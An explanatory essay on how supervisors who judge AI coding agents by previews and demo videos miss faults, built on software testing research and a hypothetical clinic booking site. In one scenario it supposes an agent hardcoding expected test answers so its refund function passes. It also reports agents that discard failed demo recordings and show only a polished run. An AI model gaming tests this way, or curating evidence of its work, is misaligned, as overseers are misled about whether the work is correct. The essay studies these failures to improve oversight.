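# What overseers miss when they judge AI agents' work by its visible output

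## What a preview is and how software is judged correct

A coding agent is an AI model that builds or changes software in many steps, using tools to edit files, run programs and read the results. The person who set the task rarely follows every step. At the end, they get a preview, such as a working web page, some screenshots or a short video. A preview shows the product in use, without the code and data behind it. It takes little time and no training to understand, and people use it to decide whether the work is finished.

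Some people judge software by its preview alone. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 users of vibe coding, the practice of describing a program in ordinary language, running what the AI tool produces and asking for changes until it seems to work. A third were professional developers, a third were novices and a third had no training in programming. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it. The only respondents who said they never check it were among those without training. These habits are self-reported. The three groups had similar opinions of the code, and all agreed that it can look right and behave wrongly. The inexperienced users know about the risk but lack the means to act on it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' accounts, lists the resulting habit of assuming that a program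 is correct because it ran as "Run-and-See Validation".

### From a request to a program

Google's tutorial for one of its agent products, *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, follows a small job from start to finish. The user asks in two sentences for a to-do list application with a web page in front and a database behind it. The agent writes an implementation plan, which the user can approve or comment on, then a task list, then the code. The user can then study the changes or accept them all "without looking into details". The agent starts the server and may open a browser, where it adds and updates a few tasks as a user would. It finishes with a written walkthrough that can include a screenshot or a recording. The user can comment directly on the picture. In the tutorial's example, the user asks for the blue theme to be made orange, a change that anyone can check from a picture alone.

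More than a picture stays behind on the computer. There is the code, a database with its tables, the settings, and logs of what happened when the program ran. All of this together is the artifact: what the agent made or changed and left behind. (Google and Cursor, another maker of coding tools, give the name "artifacts" to screenshots and recordings, which in the terms used here are previews.)

### A booking site for a clinic

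Suppose the manager of a small clinic, who does not program, asks an agent to build a booking site. Patients should be able to sign in, pick an appointment, pay a deposit, and get their money back if they cancel in time. The system should also copy its records to a second location every night. Some hours later, the manager gets a link to a preview that looks right. The sign-in page has the clinic's logo, the calendar shows free slots, a trial booking goes through, and cancelling it brings up a green "Refund issued" message.

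The manager has not seen the refund code, the payment settings or the scheduler entry that should start the backup at two in the morning. Suppose the refund code sends back the list price of the deposit, 50 euros, instead of what the patient actually paid. The wrong line is a fault, a mistake in the artifact itself. A failure is the wrong behaviour that follows when the program runs. In this case, a patient who booked with a 10-euro discount cancels and gets back 50 euros instead of the 40 she paid. The fault exists from the moment the agent writes the line, but the failure occurs only when a patient with a discount cancels, so the manager's full-price trial booking did not trigger it.

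A unit-level test calls one small piece of the program directly and checks its result. To expose the fault, it would give the refund function a booking with a list price of 50 and a payment of 40, and check that 40 comes back. A UI-level test operates the program through its user interface, as a patient would. It opens the site in a browser, signs in, books, cancels, and checks what the page then shows. Since the green message gives no amount, a UI-level test could cancel a discounted booking, run the faulty line, and still pass. Like that test, the manager with the preview sees only the page, so research on software testing is a guide to the mistakes a supervisor can catch by looking.

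### What current products show

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) compared four well-known tools, Replit, Cursor, Lovable and Bolt, by asking each to build the same simple password manager. All four first showed the user a chat window and a live view of the application, and let the user open the source code on request.

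Replit also lets the user watch the agent test the application. According to Replit's documentation page *App Testing*, the agent opens the application in a browser next to the chat, and the user can watch the cursor click through forms and menus, with mock data entered where the application needs it. Afterwards the user can watch a video replay, with sliders for jumping between parts of the test. The agent decides when enough has changed to warrant a test, so not every request ends in one. Replit lists database interactions and calls to outside services among the things the agent checks, but the user sees those checks only through the replay and a summary.

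Cursor released its version in February 2026 as *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*. Each agent has its own virtual computer, where it starts the application and uses it with mouse and keyboard. According to Cursor's *Capabilities* page, the agent then attaches screenshots, videos and log references to its pull request, the set of proposed changes that a reviewer approves or rejects. The reviewer can also take over the agent's desktop and try the program. Nelle and Robbins reported in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* that such agents create more than 30% of the pull requests Cursor merges into its own code. Cursor's product page, *The next level of autonomy*, has the slogan "Demos over diffs". A diff is a line-by-line list of what changed.

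A reply in the *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* thread on Cursor's forum describes how the agent makes the video. The agent tests first, taking a new screenshot after every click, and starts recording only once it is confident that everything works. If the demonstration then fails, the agent discards the recording, attempts a repair and records again. The result, which the reply calls a "polished demo", shows that the program got through this sequence once but omits the earlier attempts.

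According to its documentation, Devin, another coding agent, makes recordings so that a reviewer can watch, think "yep, it works" and merge. The agent reads the diff, picks the most important path through the application, writes out exact steps and sends them to the user before it begins, so that the user can object. Software then zooms the video in on each click, slows it down around captions such as "Feature confirmed working" and shortens idle time. The same page recommends ordinary test suites for exhaustive coverage.

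In its launch post for Antigravity, Google (2025) wrote that screenshots and walkthroughs give the "necessary and sufficient context" for validating the agent's work. Google was writing about changes to a user interface, where this may well be true, but it cannot be true of the clinic's backup, which has no appearance.

An important difference between live previews and recordings is who picks the input. With the running site, the clinic's manager could try a discounted booking if she thought of it. In a recording, the agent has already chosen the patient and the price.

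### The oracle problem

Suppose the manager does try a discounted booking and learns from the bank that 50 euros came back. Whether that amount is right depends on the clinic's policy and can't be determined from the program alone. Testers call whatever determines the right result an oracle, which may be a written check, a reference version of the program or a person. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) describes the general problem as distinguishing correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input.

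Their survey treats a test as a sequence of stimuli and observations. A stimulus is anything that can influence the program, including the settings and the contents of the database as well as what the user types. An observation is anything about the run that someone can detect and find meaningful, including what appears on the screen, the state of the database afterwards, the running time, and even the heat given off. An oracle *D* is a function from such sequences to true or false. For a program that squares its input *i*, the oracle accepts an output *o* exactly when *o* = *i*², but few programs people care about come with such a formula.

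*D* is a partial function, so it returns a verdict for some sequences and none for others. Barr and colleagues compare it with an imaginary oracle *G*, the ground truth, which always has the right answer. *D* is sound if whatever it accepts is correct, *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*). The manager who approves the site because its pages look right makes an unsound judgment about the refunds. Nothing she observed bears on the backup, so strictly she has no verdict on it. But the site goes live as a whole, so the missing verdict has the same effect as approval.

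An oracle can come from a formal specification, from an earlier version of the program, or from behaviour, such as a crash, that is wrong in almost any program and so needs no specification. Barr and colleagues counted 694 publications on oracles and related topics between 1978 and 2012. Of these, 317 concerned oracles from specifications, and only 56 concerned what to do when no automatic oracle is available. Yet they describe most testing in industry as done without formal specifications or automatic oracles, so a person has to check the behaviour by hand.

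The clinic is in that position. It has no specification beyond the manager's request and no earlier site, and nothing crashes. The agent could, and probably would, write its own tests. But Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, point out that when an AI system produces both the code and the tests, the tests no longer count as independent evidence. If the agent took "what they paid" to mean the list price, the refund function and its test can both contain that mistake, and the test will pass. The manager is the person who knows what the clinic meant. The software tester Michael Bolton describes another advantage of human judgement on the blog DevelopSense. A programmed check covers only what someone anticipated, while a person can recognise a problem that nobody thought of, such as a calculator that returns the right answer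 in white digits on a white background.

So a person has to judge whether the output is correct when no other oracle is available. This takes a lot of work, and Barr and colleagues devote a section of the survey to reducing it, for instance by giving people recognisable data to judge instead of arbitrary strings.

Knowing what a program should do does not help, though, if a tester cannot see what it did. Kaner illustrates this in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* with an argument from the tester Doug Hoffman. A program adds 2 and 2 and displays 4. It may also have corrupted its memory, deleted something from the disk, sent a page to the printer or sent an e-mail it had no authority to send, and the display would still show 4. Nobody can list every part of the system's state in advance, and each diagnostic alters the state that the next one examines, so in practice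 a tester can run only a few checks and has to choose which ones.

That limit applies even to experts with every instrument at hand, but an expert can choose to look in the database. Someone who has only a preview can look only at the screen. The clinic's manager knows the refund policy better than any engineer, but the green message doesn't give her the information she would need to apply it.

### What a preview is good for

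Looking at the visible output can still be a good way to check software. Thorgeirsson and colleagues note that applications with a visible interface can be slow and hard for a person to make but easy to evaluate in use. A glance at the screen reveals some faults faster than studying the code would, such as a button that covers a date, a calendar that starts on the wrong day, or text too pale to read.

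Wang and colleagues base a general proposal on this kind of observation. They define verifiability as the expected agreement between a person's judgement of the agent's output, *s*, and the true judgement, *y*\*. Anything that raises that agreement is good evidence, and its form should suit the task and the person. A web page should be shown visually, so that people can assess its design at a glance. For a data pipeline, a program that moves and transforms records, a short written summary of the main steps, including how the code handled missing values, would serve better. They argue that unit tests are precise but often unsuitable for people who cannot read them. Their position paper measures none of this and leaves open how to evaluate a verification method and how much material a person can take in before judgement suffers. The definition is still useful because it shows that a preview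 should work when the things that decide *y*\* are on the screen.

The most concrete case for video comes from a developer, Meiklejohn (2026), whose *The Structural Engineer's Other Job* describes an app for concert-goers built mostly with AI agents. The agents also wrote more than 150 automated browser tests. All of them passed, but many checked only that a button existed, not that it did anything. One button for posting a message appeared on the page but did nothing when tapped. Meiklejohn argues that thirty seconds of video reveal more about whether a feature works than a 200-line test script, and that a product manager who doesn't read code can judge the video.

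Another of Meiklejohn's bugs shows a limit of the method. When users tapped a button to say they were going to a show, the app saved their attendance and confirmed it. A post for their friends should then have appeared in the feed, but for some shows it never did. The tests had passed, and Meiklejohn had read the diff and thought it looked right. A screenshot of the confirmation would not have shown the fault either. A recording would have shown it only if whoever planned the recording had thought to open the feed and had picked one of the affected shows. Even a good recording covers only the feature it demonstrates, and changes in this codebase often affected other features. Fixes made up 24% of all commits (saved sets of changes), and they came in chains in which one fix broke something nearby.

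The clinic's manager would need different evidence for each task. A picture can show the calendar. For the refund, the manager needs a line from the payment service's own record, next to the amount the patient paid. For the backup, the manager would want to see last night's copy restored and opened, with yesterday's appointments in it.

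## How a mistake reaches the screen, or fails to

The manager's trial booking did run the faulty refund line, but the trial patient had paid the full list price, so the refund was correct. Software testing researchers describe such cases with a model that follows a mistake step by step from the code to the person who might notice it. The person can notice the mistake only if it gets through every step.

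### The four steps

*A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis* (Voas, 1990) gives three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a program to fail. The program must run the faulty line (execution), running it must make the program's internal state wrong (infection), and the wrong state must lead to wrong output (propagation). The technique is usually called PIE, after the initials of the three steps in reverse order, a name that comes from a later article, *PIE* (Voas, 1992).

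Voas wanted to find the places in a program where a mistake was most likely to go unnoticed, and gave an example for each condition. A mistake in a line that rarely runs will rarely have any effect. If a line should compute the remainder of *x* divided by 10,000,000, and *x* is nearly always positive and below 100, many wrong divisors would almost always give the right result. If a program outputs *x* times *y*, and *y* is almost always zero, *x* can be wrong on most runs while the output stays right.

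In *Test oracle strategies for model-based testing*, Li and Offutt added a fourth condition, that the tester must look at the part of the output that is wrong. They were thinking of automated tests, which often check only some of the output, and they assumed that a person testing by hand would see every failure. That assumption is reasonable for someone who reads everything a small program prints, but not for the clinic's manager, who sees a few pages of a system that also writes to a database and moves money.

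The textbook by Ammann and Offutt uses the four-step version. *Faults, Errors, Failures* (Praphamontripong, 2026) teaches it with a function that should count the zeros in a list but starts at the second entry. Given the list 4, 6, 0, the function starts in the wrong place, which infects its state, but it still returns the right answer, 1. Given 0, 4, 6, the same error makes it skip the only zero and return 0. The function fails only when the list begins with a zero.

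### An infection that disappears

The loss of an infection on the way to the output is called failed error propagation. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020) explain it with a short function in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*. The function should replace its input *x* with 2 + *x*, but the faulty version computes 3*x*. If the result is positive, the function returns its remainder on division by 4.

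| *x* | Faulty: 3*x* | Correct: 2 + *x* | Faulty result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When *x* = 4, the fault makes the result wrong. When *x* = 5, the faulty line produces 15 instead of 7, but both numbers leave a remainder of 3 after the division, so the returned value is correct. A check directly after the faulty line would catch this mistake, but a check on the returned value would not.

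The mistake stays hidden for every odd *x*, not just 5, because the faulty and correct values differ by 3*x* − (2 + *x*) = 2(*x* − 1), which is then a multiple of 4. A tester who tried 3, 5, 7 and 9 would get the right answer each time.

The row for *x* = 1 is different. There 3*x* and 2 + *x* are equal, so the state stays correct throughout even though the faulty line runs. Testers call it coincidental correctness whenever a fault runs and the output is still right. Failed error propagation is narrower because it also requires the state to have been wrong at some point. Let *s* be the state just after the faulty line and *out* the output of the faulty program, and let *s*′ and *out*′ be their counterparts in the corrected program. Error propagation has failed when *s* ≠ *s*′ but *out* = *out*′. How often this happens with real faults depends heavily on where the check is made.

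Jahangirova and colleagues also consider a version of the function that returns only whether the final number is at least zero. When *x* = 4, the faulty program holds 0 and the correct one holds 2, but both return "true". The clinic's green "Refund issued" message hides a wrong amount in the same way, because it looks the same for 40 euros as for 50.

One difference is that the 50 euros also went to the patient's bank, so the wrong amount still exists somewhere. If the web page is the program's only output, this is a case of failed error propagation. Ammann and Offutt count the program's final state as well as its output, so by their definition the error has propagated and the manager has not looked at it. Their definition is more useful to a supervisor because it distinguishes an infection that has disappeared from an error that can still be found, such as a wrong amount in a payment record.

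### Looking at the wrong part

*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) gives an example in which only the last step fails. A customer has 10 in a wallet and pays a monthly fee of 10. The program takes the money and activates the membership. It should then deactivate any account whose wallet is below zero, but someone has changed "below zero" to "zero or below", so the program deactivates the membership the customer has just paid for. The test passes because it checks only that the charge went through and that the wallet now holds 0. It doesn't check the membership status, which is wrong and is stored in the same account object as the wallet balance.

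Tests that miss wrong output are common. In *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, Baral and Offutt (2019) looked at 93 automated tests that had made a program produce wrong output. In 28 of them, the test still passed because it did not check the part that was wrong. Professional testers did worst, missing the error in 9 of 17 tests, compared with 4 of 30 for undergraduates, though these numbers are small. These 93 tests only had to check what the program printed. Baral and Offutt note that results are harder to observe when software writes to a database or sends messages to another computer, and a booking site does both.

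A well-chosen extra check can catch more than one fault. *Ripples of a Mutation* and *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) both work with mutants, which are copies of a program that researchers have each given one small deliberate mistake. The later paper describes two mutants that corrupted the same place in memory while the tests still passed. Adding one check on that place exposed both. In the clinic, comparing the amount refunded with the amount paid would likewise expose any fault that ends in a wrong refund, not just the one with discounts.

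### The chance of noticing

The model can be written as a formula. *E* stands for execution, *I* for infection, *P* for propagation and *O* for observation, and the vertical bar means "given that".

Pr(noticed) = Pr(*E*) × Pr(*I* | *E*) × Pr(*P* | *E*, *I*) × Pr(*O* | *E*, *I*, *P*)

The first three factors make up Voas's formula for how often a fault makes a program fail, which assumes that the program has no other fault. With several faults, the failure rate can differ from the formula's result, and Voas points out that removing one fault can even make a program fail more often. An automated check that reads a number also compares it with the expected one, but a person can look straight at a wrong number and accept it. The observation factor, *O*, therefore means here that the person looks at the incorrect part of the output and recognises it as wrong.

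Suppose the clinic's site has an office page showing the month's takings, and the code adds up the deposits but never subtracts the refunds. The following figures are invented. There is a 0.5 chance that the manager opens this page while trying the site, and a 0.9 chance that the data contains at least one refund, which makes the total wrong. The page rounds to tens of euros, which can hide a small partial refund, so the chance that the error reaches the screen is 0.88. The chance that the manager looks at the total and realises it is too high is 0.4.

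0.5 × 0.9 × 0.88 × 0.4 ≈ 0.16

The manager would miss the fault in about 84 sessions out of 100, even though none of the four figures looks alarming. In 24 of those 84 sessions, the wrong total would be on the screen. The figures for infection and propagation, at least, are realistic for code that tests call directly. In ten Java projects, Du and colleagues found that 64% to 94% of the test runs that reached a mutant had an infected state, and that 85% to 93% of those infections lasted to the end of the test.

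No factor can be larger than 1, so the product can never exceed its smallest factor. If only one session in a thousand includes the office page, the chance of noticing falls to about 0.0003, and giving the manager perfect judgement raises it only to 0.0008. Voas applies this property to code. A line can easily hide a fault if any one of its estimates for execution, infection or propagation is close to zero, by which he means around one in ten thousand, a threshold he admits is arbitrary. Sharper video or a more attentive viewer does not help when the faulty line never runs, or never runs on data that brings the mistake out.

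The factors must also be conditional, as in the formula. In the clinic, large refunds are both more likely to survive the rounding and easier to notice, so the errors that reach the screen are easier to catch than the average error. Voas had this problem because he estimated infection and propagation in separate experiments. For infection, he replaced a line with a variant, such as *a* − *b* for *a* + *b* (equal only when *b* is zero), and counted how often the state changed. For propagation, he altered a variable's value at random and counted how often the output changed. Multiplying the two results assumes that inputs that infect the state are no less likely than others to carry the error through.

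In the worst case, the inputs that infect are much less likely than others to propagate. Voas therefore gives a more cautious formula, the share of inputs that infect minus the share that do not propagate. With 50% infection and 70% propagation, multiplying gives 0.35, while the cautious formula gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. With 50% infection and 5% propagation, the cautious formula gives 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45. A negative result is not a valid probability, but it means that a fault at that place might never show.

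### Why the same clicks do not help

A supervisor who is unsure about a feature will often try it again, but the same clicks on the same data normally run the same lines and produce the same states. If the first attempt missed the fault, the next nine will very probably miss it too. Watching a recording twice doesn't help either, unless the viewer overlooked something that was on the screen. If each attempt instead used new data and a new path through the site, and so had an independent 0.16 chance of catching the wrong total, ten attempts would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%.

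Programs do vary a little from run to run on their own. Du and colleagues ran each unmodified test ten times to find values, such as random numbers, that changed without any mutant, and ignored them. They also had to exclude inconsistent test runs, which made up between 0.4% and 20% of the runs, depending on the project. Repeating a run can therefore reveal a fault that depends on timing or chance, but it is a poor way to find other faults.

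Repetition can also help when the program stores what happened before. In 0.5% to 6.8% of Du and colleagues' test runs, the state was still correct after the mutant first ran, but a later execution within the same run infected it. On a booking site, for example, trying to book the last free slot a second time is a different test, because the slot should no longer be available.

### Four defects in the clinic site

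The wrong total is one of four defects that the agent could have left in the site. The code that fails to subtract refunds runs whenever the office page loads. When the manager first opens the preview, there may be no cancellations in the data, so the total is correct and the fault stops at infection. Once the manager has made and cancelled a trial booking, the page shows takings of 50 euros instead of 0, which is easy to spot. A month later it might show 3,460 instead of 3,420. The error has again reached the screen, but nobody can tell that the total is wrong without adding up the payments, so it stops at observation.

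The next defect is in code that displays patients' records. Each record has its own web address ending in a number, and the code fetches the record with that number. It checks that the visitor has signed in but not that the record belongs to that visitor. This code executes on every visit to a record. But when patients open their own records, the missing check would have let them through anyway, so the program holds the same data and shows the same page as a correct program would. The program enters a wrong state only when someone requests another person's record, for instance by changing 118 to 119 in the address. It then displays the record instead of refusing, which makes the failure visible on the screen.

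In ordinary use, then, the fault stops at infection, and a thousand visits by honest patients are no evidence that the check exists. If the preview contains only one trial patient, there is no other record to ask for. Jahangirova and colleagues describe a similar but harmless fault in a date function that lacked a special branch for dates before 1970. If the missing branch would have changed the result, the error went directly into the returned value; otherwise the run was coincidentally correct. The program never held a wrong intermediate state, so closer monitoring of ordinary runs would not have revealed the fault, and someone had to try an early date.

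The third defect is in the nightly backup. The job starts at two in the morning, hits an error partway through and leaves an incomplete copy. It does not run during an afternoon preview, so the defect stops at execution. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, the preview lacks even the stimulus, which is the clock reaching two. After the first night the job has run and the final state is wrong, because the clinic has no usable copy of its records, but no page on the site shows this. If the manager keeps using the site for another month, the backup will fail about thirty more times, and each failure will stop at observation.

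Finally, suppose the clinic returns a deposit only if the patient cancels at least 48 hours ahead, and the agent can read the three tests for this rule. Instead of calculating the time left, it writes the three expected answers into the code and has the function return "refund due" in every other case. On the three tests the function returns what a correct one would, so the fault fails at the infection step, and running those tests more often cannot change that. Voas mentions a fault that gives a wrong result for just one input value, which a tester would find only by luck. The agent's function has the opposite problem, since it is sure to be right only on the inputs the tests cover.

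The manager would probably miss the mistake too when trying out the cancel button, since they are likely to pick an appointment next week, for which "refund due" is correct. If they cancelled an appointment for tomorrow morning, the green message would appear where the site should have refused, and the manager, who knows the 48-hour rule, would see the mistake immediately.

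## Unit-level tests compared with tests of the whole program

A unit-level test checks the refund function's result as soon as the function returns it. The clinic's manager sees that result only after other code has stored, formatted and displayed it, and a wrong value can disappear at any of those steps. A check close to the fault should therefore catch more. Jahangirova and colleagues measured the difference using real faults, both in single Java methods (named pieces of a program, like the refund function) and in a complete program.

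### From one method to a whole compiler

The faults came from Defects4J, a public collection of 395 bugs from six Java projects, each with the developers' fix. Jahangirova and colleagues ran the faulty and the corrected code on the same input to see when the two began to differ and whether the difference lasted. A supervisor can't make this comparison because they have no corrected version.

For the single methods, the researchers extended a test generator called EvoSuite and aimed for 1,000 different runs through each fault. They did the same with seeded faults, which a tool had made by mutating the corrected code. For the complete program, they used Closure Compiler, because the other five projects are libraries that do not run on their own. Closure Compiler reads a JavaScript file, removes dead code and writes a shorter file. They gave it several thousand files from popular GitHub projects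 and counted any difference in the output file as visible.

| | Runs that executed the fault | Wrong result visible | Wrong state, lost before the check | State never wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults, single methods | 258,372 | 139,010 (53.8%) | 0 | 119,362 (46.2%) |
| Seeded faults, single methods | 889,375 | 449,735 (50.6%) | 33,362 (3.75%) | 406,278 (45.7%) |
| Real faults, whole compiler | 528 | 424 (80.3%) | 60 (11.4%) | 44 (8.3%) |

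The column of lost errors refers to failed error propagation, in which the program's state goes wrong but its output is still right. With seeded faults, this occurred in three of the six projects, where the rate was 4.0%. It did not occur with real faults in single methods, so whenever such a method gave the right answer, its state had been right throughout.

Part of the explanation is that many real faults are close to where the method returns its result. In 35% of the methods, the fix changed the returned value directly or added a condition that returns a value or stops with an error, so a wrong state could not be lost before it affected the result. In another 13% of the bugs, the wrong value always reached the result. Jahangirova and colleagues also suspect that Java's style of many small methods contributes, and they do not extend the finding to other languages.

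The unit-level experiment found no masking inside a method, but EvoSuite could generate a large enough set of tests for only 329 of the 459 methods. One bug that EvoSuite could not handle was also in the compiler experiment. In 8 of that bug's 20 runs, the error disappeared before the faulty method returned, so real faults can be masked inside a single method.

In the other 52 masked runs of the compiler, the faulty method passed on a wrong state, which later code erased. A check on that state as it left the method would have caught the mistake. Jahangirova and colleagues conclude that developers gain little from checks in the middle of a method, but that anyone testing a whole system should check intermediate results as well as the final output. In the clinic, the payment record is one such intermediate result.

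### What the 11.4% depends on

Only four of the 22 bugs were masked in any run, and one of them accounted for 41 of the 60 masked runs. That bug also made up 200 of the 528 total runs. Without it, the masking rate falls from 11.4% to 5.8% (19 of 328 runs). Giving each of the 22 bugs equal weight also produces a rate of 5.8%.

Jahangirova and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 8.8% to 14.4%, but this treats all 528 runs as independent, and runs of the same bug have a lot in common. If we count bugs instead, 4 of 22 were subject to masking, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 40%. The size of the effect is therefore poorly known, but its direction is clear enough, because in those 52 runs a check at the end of the method would have detected an error that the final output did not show.

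More important for a supervisor, each of the 22 bugs changed the output in at least one run, although masking hid some of them in other runs. The remaining 110 bugs, 83% of the total, were in code that never ran on any of the files, even though the files came from real projects and so resemble ordinary use. A manager who clicks through a site in the usual way may likewise never run most of its faulty code.

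In the table, once a fault had run, the compiler's output was wrong in 80% of cases, compared with 54% for single methods. The bugs and inputs differed, so this is not evidence that whole-program tests are better. In nearly half of the single-method runs, the fault ran without causing an error, and that made more difference than anything that happened to errors afterwards.

In a small experiment, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, tested code that assembles the visible conversation in a chat interface for AI agents from messages that may arrive late, twice or out of order. They fixed a set of twelve checks, then asked someone who had not seen the test inputs to specify ten faults. The checks caught five. In three of the missed cases, the faulty code ran but the state stayed correct. In the other two, the state was wrong where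 no check could detect it. Xu and Tao then added new inputs, kept the same criteria, and caught the five missed faults. The person who specified the faults chose difficult ones, so five out of ten is not a typical rate, but the result shows that changing only the inputs can expose faults that a test suite misses.

Errors were also easier to detect in the compiler experiment than they are for a supervisor. Closure Compiler's entire output is a text file, and software compared that file with the correct one, so it could not miss a difference. A supervisor looking at a booking site sees only part of what the site has done and has no correct version to compare it with. Defects4J also contains only bugs that someone found and fixed, so it leaves out faults that nobody has discovered. These differences suggest that more errors fail to show up in a preview than the compiler's figure indicates.

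### Why earlier estimates range from 7.4% to 78%

Jahangirova and colleagues compare their results with eight earlier studies, which they report as finding rates from 7.4% to 78%. Much of the spread comes from mixing two measurements. The 7.4% is a rate of coincidental correctness, and the 78% is a rate of the narrower failed error propagation. One group measured both on the same tests and found that the state was never wrong in 56.4% of runs, while in 15.7% it went wrong but the error did not reach the output.

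Even for failed error propagation alone, the figures range from about 10% to 78%. The highest comes from 12 real faults in one 1,000-line C program. Four of the eight studies used programs from the Siemens suite, a set of small programs with planted faults and only whole-program tests.

Faults also differ widely in how often their errors reach the output. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by members of the same group on 148 faulty versions of ten programs. In one version, the error disappeared before reaching the output in 99.3% of the tests, while in 41 versions this never happened. An average over such a collection depends mainly on which faults the researchers included, so no single percentage can be applied to a new program.

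### Coincidental correctness by testing level

Abou Assi and colleagues then used Defects4J, the collection Jahangirova's group had used. With the help of programming students, they wrote two small detectors for nearly every bug. One detected when the faulty code had run, and the other detected when it had corrupted the program's state. Two of the researchers checked each detector. The group then ran the projects' own tests.

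Tests executed faulty code in 92,670 runs, counting a test once for each faulty version it ran on. Only 930 of those runs failed. In 56,274 the program's state never became wrong, and in the remaining 35,466 the fault was masked, meaning the state became wrong but the test still passed. There were 38.1 masked runs for every failing one. The ratio was 89.3 for Closure Compiler and 7.2 for the other five projects combined.

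Closure's tests are also by far the broadest. On average, each test runs 734 methods, compared with 9 in Commons Lang, the project with the narrowest tests. Across the six projects, masking was more common in those whose tests covered more methods, though Abou Assi and colleagues call the trend "not very strong". With only six projects, and Closure so different from the rest, it is hard to separate the effect of the level of testing from the peculiarities of a compiler.

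Abou Assi and colleagues found tens of thousands of masked tests, while Jahangirova and colleagues found no masking in single methods on the same bugs, mainly because the two groups judged success differently. Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything visible outside the method with the correct version. A project's own tests often check only part of the result, and Abou Assi and colleagues also count a test as masked when it passes because it doesn't check the part of the final state that is wrong. Their figure therefore includes errors that remained in the final state as well as errors that disappeared before it.

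Errors that nobody looked at may make up a large part of what tests miss. In *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants*, up to 84% of the mutants that had survived a project's tests could be detected after the researchers augmented those tests. The sample is also lopsided, because most of these tests must have passed while the bug was still in the code, or the developers would have found it sooner. Even so, a person looking at a preview is more like a test that checks part of the result than like software that compares all of it.

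Abou Assi and colleagues examined 464 masked whole-program tests of two Java tools, JTidy and NanoXML, to find out where errors disappear. In every test, the state was still wrong when the faulty function was about to return, and the error disappeared later. This is consistent with the 52 compiler runs. However, a unit-level test would not necessarily have caught all 464, because the state they compared included the function's local variables, which cease to exist when it returns.

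*Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) adds evidence from cruder faults, made by deleting a method's whole body. The method was generally fewer calls away from the test when the effect of the deletion reached the test but went unchecked than when the effect disappeared before reaching it.

The number of values that can enter a piece of code, divided by the number that can come out, helps explain why distance matters. If five inputs lead to five different outputs, the ratio is 1 and a wrong input always changes the output. If the five inputs lead to only two outputs, the ratio is 2.5, and a wrong input will often produce the same output as the right one. A longer path is more likely to contain a step with a high ratio. In the clinic, a refund can be any whole amount from 0 to 50 euros, and the site shows the same green message for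 all 51 amounts, so the ratio is 51. Printing the amount in the message would bring it down to 1.

### Where testing through the interface does better

A test that calls a piece of code directly can put it into situations that never arise in the real program. In *Exploring Realistic Program Behavior*, Gross, Fraser and Zeller (2012) ran Randoop on five Java programs for 15 minutes each. Randoop, which generates unit tests by combining method calls at random, reported 181 failures. The researchers spent three to four minutes examining each one, and none was a defect that a user could trigger.

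In an address book program, 112 failures all occurred because the generated tests created two address books and mixed up their categories. The real program only ever has one. Gross and colleagues compare this to building a car with two steering wheels and finding that they conflict.

*EXSYST*, by Gross, Fraser and Zeller, presents their own tool, which tests a program through its windows instead. It clicks buttons and types text, looking for sequences of actions that run as much of the code as possible. On the same five programs, it generated 6,373 tests, of which 248 failed. Six errors caused all of these failures, and a user could reproduce every one. In the address book, pressing "Apply" with no contact selected caused an error. A calculator displayed one thousand as "1,000" but could not parse the comma, so entering 500 × 2 + 1 made it fail.

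The tool also ran more of the code than Randoop, averaging 61.5% compared with 40.9%. That weakens the assumption that only direct calls can reach deep into a program, although the tool ran just 25.3% of the code in a presentation program.

These results concern tests that a machine generated without information about what the programs were for. A developer writing a unit test by hand would not normally invent a second address book. More importantly for the clinic, both tools detected failure by errors such as crashes, which can be recognised without knowing the program's purpose. Neither tool would have reported a refund of 50 euros instead of 40, because it causes no such error.

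Tests that run through the interface can also raise false alarms. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Romano, Song and colleagues (2021) collected 235 flaky interface tests from 62 web and Android projects in *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests*. Even if a real user could make the same sequence of clicks, a failure does not always mean that the program is wrong.

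Whole-program tests also cover the connections between units. Suppose the clinic's cancellation page sends amounts in cents to a refund function that expects euros. Both pass their unit tests, because each does what its developer intended. A trial cancellation would refund 5,000 euros instead of 50, or fail because the payment service refuses it. Either result is easy to notice for someone who looks at the payment.

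Testing a unit directly does not help if the test gets its expected result from the code being tested. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes an example from an air traffic control simulator. A waiting aircraft flies a racetrack pattern whose width is twice its turning radius, and the radius grows with the square of the speed. A seeded fault lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24% narrower, an error that is plainly visible when the pattern is drawn to scale. The test allowed a deviation of only 6% but still passed, because it calculated the expected width with the same function at the same wrong speed.

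When Canedo took the expected value from the published flight procedure instead, the test caught 8 more of the 46 seeded faults. Distance does not explain this kind of miss. In another trial, Canedo kept a test and the code around it unchanged and varied only which part of the program received the seeded faults. With the same repair, the test caught three more faults in one case and no more in the other. All of these results come from one simulator, whose developer also wrote the tests and the paper. Tests that an agent writes for its own program carry the same risk.

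### Unit tests and integration tests

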